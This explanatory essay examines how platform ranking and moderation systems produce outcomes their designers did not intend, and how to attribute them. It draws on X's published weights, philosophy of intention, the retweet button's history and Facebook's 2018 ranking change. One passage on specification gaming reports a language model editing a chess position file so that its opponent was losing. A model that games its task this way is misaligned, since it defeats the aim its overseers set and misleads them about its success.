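# Whether algorithmic platforms produce outcomes their designers did not intend, and how to attribute them

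## How platforms rank posts and remove them

Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) use software called ranking systems, or recommender systems, to choose and order the posts each user sees. They also use software for content moderation, which means finding posts that break the rules and acting on them, for example by deleting them.

A woman with three hundred followers might post a clumsy joke and wake to thousands of insults from strangers, though nobody at the platform planned the pile-on. Wallace reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026) that automated systems at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took down the No Kings protest coalition and the page of a Florida Senate candidate in the autumn of 2026. Meta blamed errors in its systems. In what sense are such outcomes unintended, and how much of each comes from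 the platform's design and how much from its users?

### Three ways a post spreads

A post can reach people because they subscribe to its author, because someone they follow passes it on, or because an algorithm picks it for them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan drew this distinction in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University.

Under the subscription model, the joke reaches at most three hundred followers. Facebook and Twitter both began this way in the 2000s, before either had a reshare button. That button creates the network model, in which each follower who reshares the joke exposes their own followers to it. Some of those followers reshare it in turn, so the post can travel many steps from its author. Twitter worked almost entirely this way until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. In the algorithmic model, the software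 shows the joke to the users it predicts will respond to it, regardless of whom they follow. TikTok's "For You" page comes closest to the pure form of this model.

No large platform uses only one model, and over two decades the industry has moved from subscription through networks towards algorithms. Ranking matters even where users see only what they or their friends chose, because few people read to the end of a feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Because platforms mix models, strangers can come to a pile-on in two ways. Someone they follow may have reshared the joke with a scornful comment, which requires no prediction by software, or a ranking system may have shown it to them.

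### One post through a ranking system

A company may want advertising revenue, contented users who come back, and perhaps some civic good. These goals do not determine which of two posts should come first in one person's feed, because nobody can measure how that single choice affects revenue or contentment a year later. Platforms therefore use engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for an aim they cannot measure directly. Narayanan defines engagement as any score computed only from users' moment-to-moment actions, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. It is a practical proxy because every post in a feed yields this feedback within seconds.

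X published working code for its "For You" feed in 2026, so outsiders can inspect the steps. When a user opens the app, the system first collects candidate posts from two main sources, according to the guide to the code (X, 2026). One is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search across the whole platform, which represents the user and each post as a list of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

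A trained model takes each remaining candidate and predicts what this user would do on seeing it. A developer's walk-through of the August 2026 code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty such predictions, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a copied link, a block and a report to the moderators. The system combines them into one number:

S(u, p) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, p)

Here u is the user, p is the post, and a is an action. P(a | u, p) is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that user u will take action a if the feed shows them post p. The weight wₐ is a positive or negative number that sets how much action a counts. The system multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the products for all the actions (Σ) to get the score S. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. A few terms use a predicted quantity instead of a probability, such as the number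 of seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

The August release included X's actual weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article for a Russian security news site, listed 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for sharing a copied link. The negative weights were −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action. It does not count likes or reports already received, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a comment to the code the next day to explain this. On average, the predicted probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like, so a report needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

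The calculation below shows how the joke might rank for a viewer who follows a well-known photographer and has never heard of the woman who wrote the joke. The weights are X's from August 2026, the probabilities are illustrative, and the table leaves out all other actions.

| Action | Weight | Probability, photograph | Contribution | Probability, joke | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
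| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.002 | 0.0001 | −0.023 |
| Score | | | 0.073 | | 0.137 |

The viewer is five times as likely to like the photograph as the joke, but the joke still scores nearly twice as high because people tend to reply to posts like it. X's list of predicted actions has a single entry for replies, so an insult adds as much through that term as a compliment. The negative terms, such as the one for reports, lower the scores of posts that attract hostile attention, and a small change in a predicted probability can change the ranking. X multiplies the score of a post from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.75, which reduces the joke's score to 0.102, still higher than the photograph's. The photograph would rank first only if the model put the chance of the viewer reporting the joke above roughly 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in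 10,000 in the table.

After adding up a post's score, the system makes several other adjustments. To stop one prolific author from filling the feed, it multiplies the score of that author's second post by 0.625 and those of later posts by smaller factors, but never by less than 0.25. It can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, which helps newcomers find an audience. The joke would qualify for this lift. The system selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35. The other 15 are spares that replace any posts removed by a final check for spam, violence and similar content.

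X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, meaning that staff no longer specify which properties of a post the model should use to estimate relevance. Staff still set the weight on each reaction, and they revise these weights often. Mick, a user who posted the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* about the latest code, reports that by December 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had moved to −55.72. Mick also reports that X had added labels for posts that fish for replies, with a note that predicted replies to such posts do not count towards their rank, but could not confirm that X had switched this rule on.

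Published code has limits as evidence. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, the computer scientist John Thickstun said that an earlier release in 2026 was "redacted" and made real auditing impossible. The August release included the model's weights and training code, but it supplies synthetic data for experiments. An outsider can therefore check the arithmetic but cannot recompute the probabilities for a real user.

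Facebook's feed follows similar steps, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026. The software gathers posts from friends, followed pages and groups, leaves out those already flagged as breaking the rules, and uses a lightweight model to cut the rest to about 500. Larger models then make predictions about each post, and the system orders the 500 by a relevance score. A separate system handles posts from accounts the user does not follow. Its predictions, listed in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, include how long the user will look at a post and whether they will share it or take a screenshot. Neither description gives the weights applied to the predictions.

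Older accounts of these systems are out of date. In 2010 Facebook ranked posts with EdgeRank, a short formula that multiplied a hand-written estimate of the user's closeness to the poster by a hand-set weight for the type of post, and favoured newer items. Machine learning replaced it, and in 2018 Facebook built its score around what it called meaningful social interactions, with weights that became notorious. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, then by expected watch time. Twitter first published a weighted formula in 2023, and had already updated the file once when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that platforms change such weights frequently.

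### One post through moderation

Platforms moderate posts according to written rules, such as Facebook's Community Standards, which forbid hate speech and drug sales, among other things. People can't check billions of posts a day against these rules, so engineers train a classifier, a model that learns from examples that human reviewers have labeled as breaking a rule or not. The classifier gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the post is to break the rule. Staff choose a threshold, and the system removes any post whose score reaches it.

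Suppose a classifier for violent content gives a photograph of an injured protester a score of 0.90. The platform removes the photograph if its threshold is 0.85 and leaves it up if the threshold is 0.95, even though the rule and the classifier are the same. A higher threshold wrongly removes fewer harmless posts but leaves up more harmful ones. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Meta would raise its thresholds. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes him as saying that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". For less severe violations, Meta would act only after someone reported a post.

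Meta wrote in *How technology detects violations* (2023) that most removals happen automatically, with no human decision about the individual post. For most types of violation, its technology had found more than 90% of the content Meta acted on before any user reported it. That figure excludes violations Meta never caught. Meta says its technology also determines whether to act on reported posts it can analyse, so a user's report may not lead to human review.

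Users can appeal a decision they think is wrong, and the platform may restore the post. Appeals are meant to correct the classifier's mistakes, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who appealed a wrongful ban often dealt only with more AI. Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that users now find mistaken removals harder to reverse, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta denied that its moderation is dysfunctional and pointed to the right of appeal. The company plans to combine newer AI systems with a strengthened team of specialists, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*.

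Platforms can also demote a post instead of deleting it. Demotion, which users often call shadowbanning, uses the ranking system to show the post to fewer people. The effect can be out of proportion to the size of the demotion. In a simulated network, Narayanan found that a 10% cut in the chance that a user sees a post hardly changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. X applies stricter rules to posts it recommends from strangers than to posts from accounts the viewer follows. One reason is that some of its spam detectors are designed to catch as much spam as possible, which produces more false alarms. A false alarm then loses an author new readers but not existing followers. Authors could rarely tell that their posts had been limited in this way. In August 2026 X began testing a tool that shows users the labels limiting their posts, as Hutchinson reported in *X shares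 new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026).

### Four layers of objective

People speak of a platform's "objective" at four layers, and disputes about whether an outcome was intended often depend on which one they mean. The broadest is the company's business goal, which executives set and which is to earn revenue, mainly from advertising, and keep users returning. Each feature then has a stated aim, which product managers write and the company publishes. Meta's stated aim for Facebook Feed is to show first what each user will find "most valuable and relevant", and its stated aim in moderation is to enforce the Community Standards.

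A server cannot record value, however, so engineers and data scientists write an encoded objective, the quantity they build the software to predict or maximise. At X this is the weighted sum. For Facebook Feed, Meta lists the chance that a user will scroll past a post, open it in full screen, or look up who else liked it, and the time they will spend on a linked website. Meta also lists the chance that a user will click "Show more", which is closer to a considered preference. In the same passage, Meta treats content that users find valuable and content they are "most likely to engage with" as the same thing. In moderation, the encoded objective is agreement with the reviewers' past labels, together with a threshold. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) says that artificial intelligence teams build general models that recognise images or analyse text, and that integrity teams,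 who are responsible for enforcing policy at scale, build the enforcement tools on top of them.

The remaining layer is the trained system's behaviour, or which posts it puts first and which it deletes. This behaviour arises when training fits a model to records of what millions of users did, so nobody writes it directly. Analysts learn about it from experiments and complaints, and engineers may then change a weight or a threshold. Some years ago, many Netflix users complained that the service seemed to match thumbnails to their race, for instance by advertising a film to Black users with a picture of two minor Black characters. Netflix answered that it does not ask users for their race. Narayanan points out that both can be true, because viewing habits differ somewhat between racial groups, and a system that sorts people by what they watched can end up sorting them roughly by race without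 any engineer having programmed it to.

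## When an outcome counts as unintended

Netflix's engineers may never have expected thumbnails to vary with viewers' race, or they may have expected it, or they may have noticed it later and done nothing about it. People call the outcome "unintended" in all three cases, although the cases differ in what the designers knew and wanted.

Sometimes the designers did not foresee the outcome. Sometimes they foresaw it but did not want it. Staff who set a moderation threshold, for example, know that the system will delete some harmless photographs but would prefer that it deleted none. In other cases the designers wanted the outcome as a means to something else. A product manager who promotes quarrels because they bring replies may dislike the quarrels, but the plan depends on them. And sometimes designers learn of an outcome after launch and leave the feature as it is, although they could reduce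 the harm.

An outcome is unintended if the designers neither aimed at it nor used it as a means to an aim, whether or not they foresaw it. By this definition, the product manager intends the quarrels, though only as a means to another aim. The moderation staff expect the deletions but do not intend them. A tolerated outcome is an unintended one that the people in charge know about and could reduce but leave in place.

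### Why plans misfire

Sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* lists five reasons why deliberate actions have results that nobody expected. Twitter's retweet button, which reshares posts, illustrates four of them. Chris Wetherell, the developer who led the team that built the button in 2009, described its history ten years later in BuzzFeed News' *How the Retweet Ruined the Internet*.

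One cause is ignorance of relevant facts, either because nobody could know them or because finding out would take too long. Before 2009, Twitter users who wanted to pass on a post had to copy its text, type "RT" and the author's name, and send the result. This made them look at what they were sharing for a moment. Wetherell's team, which built the retweet button, did not anticipate how much more impulsively people would share once the button removed that moment.

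Merton's second cause is error, which often comes from the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. Technology companies routinely turned things that users did by hand into product features, and in 2009 they did so without much thought. The retweet helped draw journalists and politicians to Twitter, and Facebook followed Twitter's example by introducing a share button on mobile phones eight days after the 2012 US election.

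Merton called another cause the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants the immediate result so much that they do not consider what else may follow. Wetherell recalled that his colleagues talked about earthquakes and emergency response, where fast sharing does good, and that the question of what people would be sharing came up only two or three times.

Basic values can similarly narrow attention when people feel bound to act whatever the consequences. Merton's example was Protestant asceticism. Believers worked hard and spent little as a religious duty, but this made them rich, which undermined their asceticism. Wetherell had hoped that the retweet button would raise voices from underrepresented communities. He remembered thinking, "We put power in the hands of people", but by 2019 he was adding "Oh no" to the phrase, alarmed by what he had once hoped for.

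The remaining cause is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that changes the behaviour it describes. The retweet button offers no clear example, but publishing a ranking formula can have a similar effect. If authors learn that X gives a copied link far more weight than a like, they can ask followers to copy links. As more authors do this, a copied link becomes a weaker sign that people value a post.

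Merton's causes explain only outcomes that nobody foresaw, and they excuse some of these more than others. The retweet team could hardly have measured how much copying restrained people before removing that step, but it could have asked more often what people would share. Merton also warned against trusting what people say afterwards about their purposes. His example was a thrown horseman who declared that he was simply dismounting. When an outcome is harmful, a company has the opposite temptation, to deny a purpose that it had.

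### Intending and foreseeing

Philosophers use the doctrine of double effect to separate intended harms from merely foreseen ones. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In the usual illustration, one pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, while another bombs a military target knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first raid and may permit the second.

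The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives four traditional conditions for permissibly causing harm as a side effect. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the harm must not be the means to the good effect, and there must be a serious enough reason to accept the harm. A plausible further condition is that the person tries to minimise the harm and considers less harmful alternatives. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that this can require people to take on extra risk or give up some of the benefit.

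Even under the doctrine, showing that a harm was unintended is not enough to justify the harm. A moderation team that deletes harmless photographs while trying to remove violent ones meets the condition on intention. The team must still show that its threshold for removal prevents enough harm to justify the wrongful deletions, and that it has tried to reduce them, for instance through a working appeals process.

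In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the legal philosopher Duff distinguishes an intended effect from a side effect by asking whether the action would have failed, at least in part, if the effect had not occurred. He applies this test to Barrett, who tried to free Irish republican friends from jail by blowing a hole in the prison wall, and killed twelve people living nearby. Barrett's plan would have succeeded just as well if nobody had died, so he did not intend the deaths, even if he was certain they would happen. Wrongful deletions are likewise a side effect of moderation, since a moderation team would count a month without them as a success. But the product manager does intend users to quarrel, because the plan would fail if they stopped.

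The test is harder to apply when the harm is very close to the means. When users on X pile on someone, the insults are the replies that the ranking formula predicts and rewards. Executives might say that they wanted replies and regretted the hostility. A critic could answer that, for this post, wanting the replies amounted to wanting the insults. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged. Evidence about the business can narrow the dispute. The hostility looks like a side effect if friendly replies would serve the company equally well and it tries to favour them, but much more like a means if executives know that hostility brings in the extra replies they are counting on.

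Duff also distinguishes intending an effect from bringing it about intentionally. On his account, people intentionally bring about an expected side effect if it gave them a reason not to act. In his example, a man crosses a snow-covered lawn knowing that he will leave marks, though that is not why he crosses. Usually it would be odd to say that he marked the snow intentionally. But if there was a reason to leave the snow untouched, someone can fairly ask why he marked it, and it makes sense to say that he did so intentionally. Executives who expected pile-ons could therefore truthfully deny intending them and still have caused them intentionally.

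### How people judge side effects

Whether an effect is harmful also seems to influence whether ordinary speakers call it intentional. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about that effect and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the predicted effect follows.

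82% of the people who read about the harm said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. 77% of those who read about the help said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern among 42 people who read about a lieutenant ordering soldiers to a hilltop. When the order moved the soldiers into enemy fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of enemy fire, 70% said he had not intentionally moved them out of it. Across both experiments, readers gave average ratings of 4.8 for blame in the harmful cases and 1.4 for praise in the helpful ones, on a scale from 0 to 6.

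The result has replicated well. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the chairman stories to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found a larger gap than Knobe had: 90.5% called the harm intentional, and 92.5% said the help was not. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think the meaning of "intentionally" includes a moral judgement, while others think readers infer further attitudes in the chairman who does harm. Researchers also dispute whether the readers are making a mistake. Duff's account suggests that they might not be. Harm to the environment is a reason against the programme, so the chairman must answer for it, whereas the help is neither his reason for acting nor a reason against it.

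The effect is a problem for the doctrine of double effect. If people call a harm intended because they already think it wrong, they cannot then use the intention to prove it wrong.

The Knobe effect is also relevant to how the public judges platform companies. Michael and Szigeti, in *The Group Knobe Effect*, found a similar asymmetry in judgments about the side effects of groups' actions, and it persisted when they asked about the group as a whole rather than its individual members. People who believe that a platform expected pile-ons and did not care will therefore probably say that it caused them intentionally, but they are less likely to say that it intentionally created the friendships that began on the same feed. Their answers show that they blame the company, but are weak evidence of what it was trying to do. The comparison is also limited because the vice-president in Knobe's story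 warns the chairman beforehand, while users seldom know what a platform's staff foresaw.

Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence about platforms in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*. In 2024 they held design workshops with 21 adults who reported having depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, and collected their explanations of what their feeds did. Participants believed that companies had made deliberate choices that affected their mental well-being, to make money by keeping them on the app. One said that companies "know their algorithm is addictive". This belief affected how participants saw reminders to take a break, which they found patronising from the platform but helpful from video creators.

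Participants thought some outcomes were unintended, such as feeds revealing private information when someone nearby could see recommended posts about mental health. Some also found comfort in posts about other people's experiences, but Milton and colleagues report no participants saying that the companies meant to provide it. This resembles Knobe's asymmetry, although the workshops did not test for it and the group was too small to represent users in general. The participants were also partly right, because platforms do build their rankings around predicted engagement. Showing that a company set out to affect anyone's mental health would require further evidence.

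### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Some critics would judge a platform by its results and ignore what its designers say they wanted. They often quote Stafford Beer, the British management consultant who coined the phrase "the purpose of a system is what it does" and used it in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*. Beer saw no point in crediting a system with a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve. One of his examples was a car company that was slow to move spare parts between repair shops. The company may have wanted to avoid tying up money in stock, but to Beer, waiting for his car, it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He admitted that such examples could be absurd, and took them to support the idea that "purpose is imputed to a system by its observer". The technologist Dash (2024) goes further in *Systems*, advising people to start by assuming that designers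 built a system to produce exactly the results it does.

In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander criticized Beer's phrase on Astral Codex Ten. By the same reasoning, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital tries to cure everyone but often fails because cancer is hard to cure, and the carbon dioxide is a side effect of moving people. Alexander also complained that people who use the phrase tend to pick a system's worst effect and call that its one true purpose.

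Alexander answered his readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, whose title abbreviates Beer's phrase. A reader named Rob gave what may be the best defence of the phrase. As a consultant, Beer kept meeting clients who protected failing systems by repeating what the systems were for. Rob argued that people who know a system's results and keep it running have tacitly accepted those results, and can no longer claim that its real purpose is something else. He recalled a joke about a man who replaces every outdoor cat that coyotes eat with a new one from the shelter, and so is feeding shelter cats to coyotes, whatever he intends. Alexander replied that he rarely saw anyone defend a failing system by repeating its purpose. Defenders usually say that the system needs more money, or that someone else should change.

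Alexander's strongest argument is that different accounts of a hospital's purpose predict different behavior. If a hospital wants to cure as many patients as possible, it will eventually adopt a cheap and easy policy that raises its cure rate. If its purpose were to cure exactly 66%, it would reject the policy, which no real hospital would do. Leah Libresco Sargeant, another reader, drew a similar test from double effect, based on whether the system would switch to doing the good without the bad if it could. Alexander found this useful but hard to apply when people within a system disagree. If a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive, the donors and junior staff might welcome the change while the chief executive opposed it, so it is unclear whether the charity as a whole would switch.

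Alexander is right that Beer's phrase fails as a definition of purpose, because it would erase the difference between the moderation team that regrets its mistakes and the product manager who needs the quarrels. Rob's argument still works if it concludes that people have accepted a result, which is a weaker claim than that the result is their purpose. Executives who turn down a cheap way to reduce a known harm show that they give the harm little weight. Their refusal proves less if the remedy is expensive. But if it is expensive because the harm brings in money, the harm may be a means to that revenue after all.

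### The retweet button from 2009 to 2019

The designers of the retweet button intended some of its effects and not others. Twitter wanted posts to spread more easily, and they did. "It did a lot of what it was designed to do," Wetherell told BuzzFeed News. Saving users the work of copying was a means to that aim. Mob attacks were neither an aim nor a means. By Duff's test they were unintended, because the button would have been no less successful in 2009 if no mob had ever used it. On Dash's starting assumption, the designers would have built the button to produce mobs, but also to spread news about earthquakes quickly.

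Wetherell said that no one at Twitter had anticipated how the retweet button would change the way people used the platform, according to the BBC's *Twitter's retweet inventor says idea was 'loaded weapon'*. He was recalling what all his colleagues had thought ten years earlier, and his account partly excuses him. But he was hardly protecting his reputation, since he compared releasing the button to handing a loaded weapon to a four-year-old.

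In 2014 Wetherell watched Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry. Participants used retweets to coordinate their attacks, and Wetherell said they could spread a false picture of a person faster than the person could respond. The technologist Andy Baio examined 316,669 Gamergate tweets from a 72-hour period and found that about 69% were retweets. Participants relied heavily on the retweet button, though some of them would presumably have copied posts by hand without it. Wetherell took his concerns to a small circle of social media engineers. He remembered one of them replying, "This is not something we need to think about."

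By 2019 Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, was saying publicly that he was thinking about the incentives retweets created. He suggested that letting people add a comment might make them think before sharing. Jason Goldman, who had been head of product when Wetherell built the retweet button, thought retweets with comments were the biggest problem, because people used them to mock others.

Twitter had ways to reduce the harm without removing the retweet button. In 2019, WhatsApp limited forwarding to five people at a time and reported a significant fall in forwarded messages. David Rand, who studies misinformation at MIT, suggested preventing users from retweeting articles they had not opened. Wetherell opposed abolishing the button because people could then pay users with large audiences to spread their messages. He proposed suspending it for audiences that regularly amplified awful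 posts.

BuzzFeed News concluded that Twitter and Facebook had barely changed the mechanism, and that they kept it because of advertising revenue. Retweets carry sponsored posts to more people at no extra cost to the advertiser. This gave Twitter a reason to want posts to spread, but it does not show that Twitter wanted mobs. The 2019 attacks therefore fit the definition of a tolerated outcome better than that of a means.

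| Date | Person or body | What they knew or did | Status of mob attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Wetherell's team at Twitter | Rarely asked what people would share | Unforeseen, by Wetherell's account |
| 2014 | Wetherell | Watched Gamergate and raised his concerns with other engineers | Known to him, but he may have had no power to change the button |
| 2014 | Twitter's executives | Wetherell's account leaves open what they knew | Undetermined |
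| 2019 | Dorsey, as chief executive | Discussed the button's incentives and kept it | Tolerated |

The same change can happen much faster. Suppose a platform launches a feature in January 2025 and nobody there expects pile-ons. Safety staff report pile-ons in June, and the executives read the report but change nothing. In January 2027 a spokesperson says the pile-ons were unintended, and a critic says the company has knowingly allowed them for a year and a half. Both are right, because the spokesperson is describing the launch and the critic is describing what the executives did after June 2025.

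A claim that an outcome was unintended needs to specify a date and a named person or body. "Twitter" in 2014 could mean an engineer who saw the harm but could not change the product, or an executive who could change it but did not know about the harm. Records from the time are better evidence on both points than an interview ten years later, which is why the internal warnings at Facebook and the company documents disclosed in court matter so much.

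## Specification gaming and Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by a score it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, saying the change would bring friends and families closer. By the end of the year, its own researchers were writing that the score favoured outrage. Outsiders can follow what staff knew and when because Frances Haugen, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, shared more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues have since published many of them in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*.

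The episode resembles a failure that AI researchers call specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020), a survey from the AI laboratory DeepMind, defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and they rewarded the arm for the height of the red brick's underside. The arm learned to flip the red brick over instead, which was easier than stacking it and still raised its underside.

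Language models have done similar things. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told several models to win at chess against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that stored the position of the pieces so that its opponent was losing.

Krakovna and colleagues blame such behaviour on the people who specified the task, because the learning algorithm did what it was rewarded for doing. A better algorithm can make the problem worse by finding a loophole that a weaker one would miss. They note that the same inventiveness produced AlphaGo's 37th move, which surprised human Go experts, and they know of no objective way to separate brilliant surprises from bad ones. To tell them apart, an observer has to know what the designers wanted, so calling Facebook's case specification gaming requires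 evidence about Facebook's aims.

### Bad proxies, Goodhart's law and misuse

A badly chosen proxy is a poor measure of its target from the start. For example, if a platform measures interest in a post by how long it stays on screen, and many users leave their phones on the table with a post open, the measure will overstate interest even if the platform never uses it to rank posts.

Goodhart's law is about proxies that once worked. Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. If people comment mainly on posts by friends they care about, for example, comments are a fair sign of closeness. When a feed starts to rank by comments, it also lifts posts that draw comments for other reasons, and people who notice this write more of them. Comments then become a less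 and less reliable sign of closeness, even though people keep writing them.

Specification gaming is one way Goodhart's law comes true. It happens when something that searches for high scores, such as a learning algorithm, finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, also call it reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* names content recommendation, self-driving vehicles and algorithmic trading as settings where the results could be catastrophic.

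Deliberate misuse by outsiders differs from all of these because the outsiders have their own aims and know what they are exploiting. Merrill and Oremus (2021) give an example in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, their *Washington Post* article on the Haugen documents. Until September 2020, Facebook counted a comment of just "yes" or a single full stop as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

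### Two motives for one metric

When Mark Zuckerberg announced the change, he said product managers would stop trying to help people find relevant content and would instead help them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching video was worse for people's well-being than talking to others. He expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, and presented this as a sacrifice. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, told CNN that the company had been slightly overvaluing time spent on the platform.

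*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that staff also discussed a motive the company publicised less, which was the fear that users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. Personal posts, such as those people write when a dog dies, had been declining for years despite Facebook's attempts to stop the decline. Staff never worked out why, though they suspected that professional video was crowding out posts by ordinary people. In a training video, one employee gave both reasons together, saying that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

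The two motives recommend the same score as long as friendly conversation is what produces comments. They come apart when quarrels produce comments too.

### How staff set the weights

The News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and wanted a formula by the end of the year. In an internal note, staff asked how they could use rigorous science to decide how much a like should count relative to a comment "in a little over one month". Metz reports in the CNN Business article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Staff also analysed experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write after each kind of feedback. The weights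 therefore partly reflected what made people post more, rather than what made them feel closer to their friends.

The note gave these final values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give different values for replies to invitations but agree on the rest. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A reshare or message could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

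Some of these choices fit poorly with the research behind them. Many survey respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. But a reshare with a few words of text earned 30 points. The test for significance was based on length and attachments, not tone, so a five-word insult counted as much as a five-word condolence. The closeness multipliers do reflect the research, since respondents had also said that who they interacted with mattered more than how.

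Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the note doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts, thought such a change called for thousands of different tests because it rewired the whole network. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had drawn on significant research and had run three tests on subsets of users before launch. She added that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed already took likes, comments and shares into account.

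### Anger, reshares and the people who adapted

The five-point value for emoji reactions predated MSI. Facebook had added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" beside the like button, and from 2017 its ranking software counted each as five likes. Merrill and Oremus report that the company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so shows a stronger feeling. In public, the company said it weighted reactions only "a little more than likes".

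The outcome was not wholly unforeseen. Nieman Lab (2021) reproduced a message in which an employee, playing devil's advocate, asked whether the five-fold weight would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable content. But the employee was only raising a possibility, and so knew less than an executive who had read a finding would have known.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the *Post* made it sound as if Facebook had set out to promote anger, when all five new emojis had the same weight. This is a good objection on the question of intention. Anger was also the least used reaction, with 429 million clicks a week against 11 billion for "love", according to a 2020 document. At five points each, that is about 2 billion points a week for anger and 55 billion for love. The problem was that angry clicks were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality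 news and anti-vaccine posts, as Facebook's data scientists found in 2019.

Repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, months after Facebook introduced MSI, found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained by email that Facebook was rewarding his company's most divisive work. A post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's researchers checked his complaint. In November 2018 one of them reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. The researcher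 concluded that the financial incentives Facebook's algorithms created did "not appear to be aligned with our mission".

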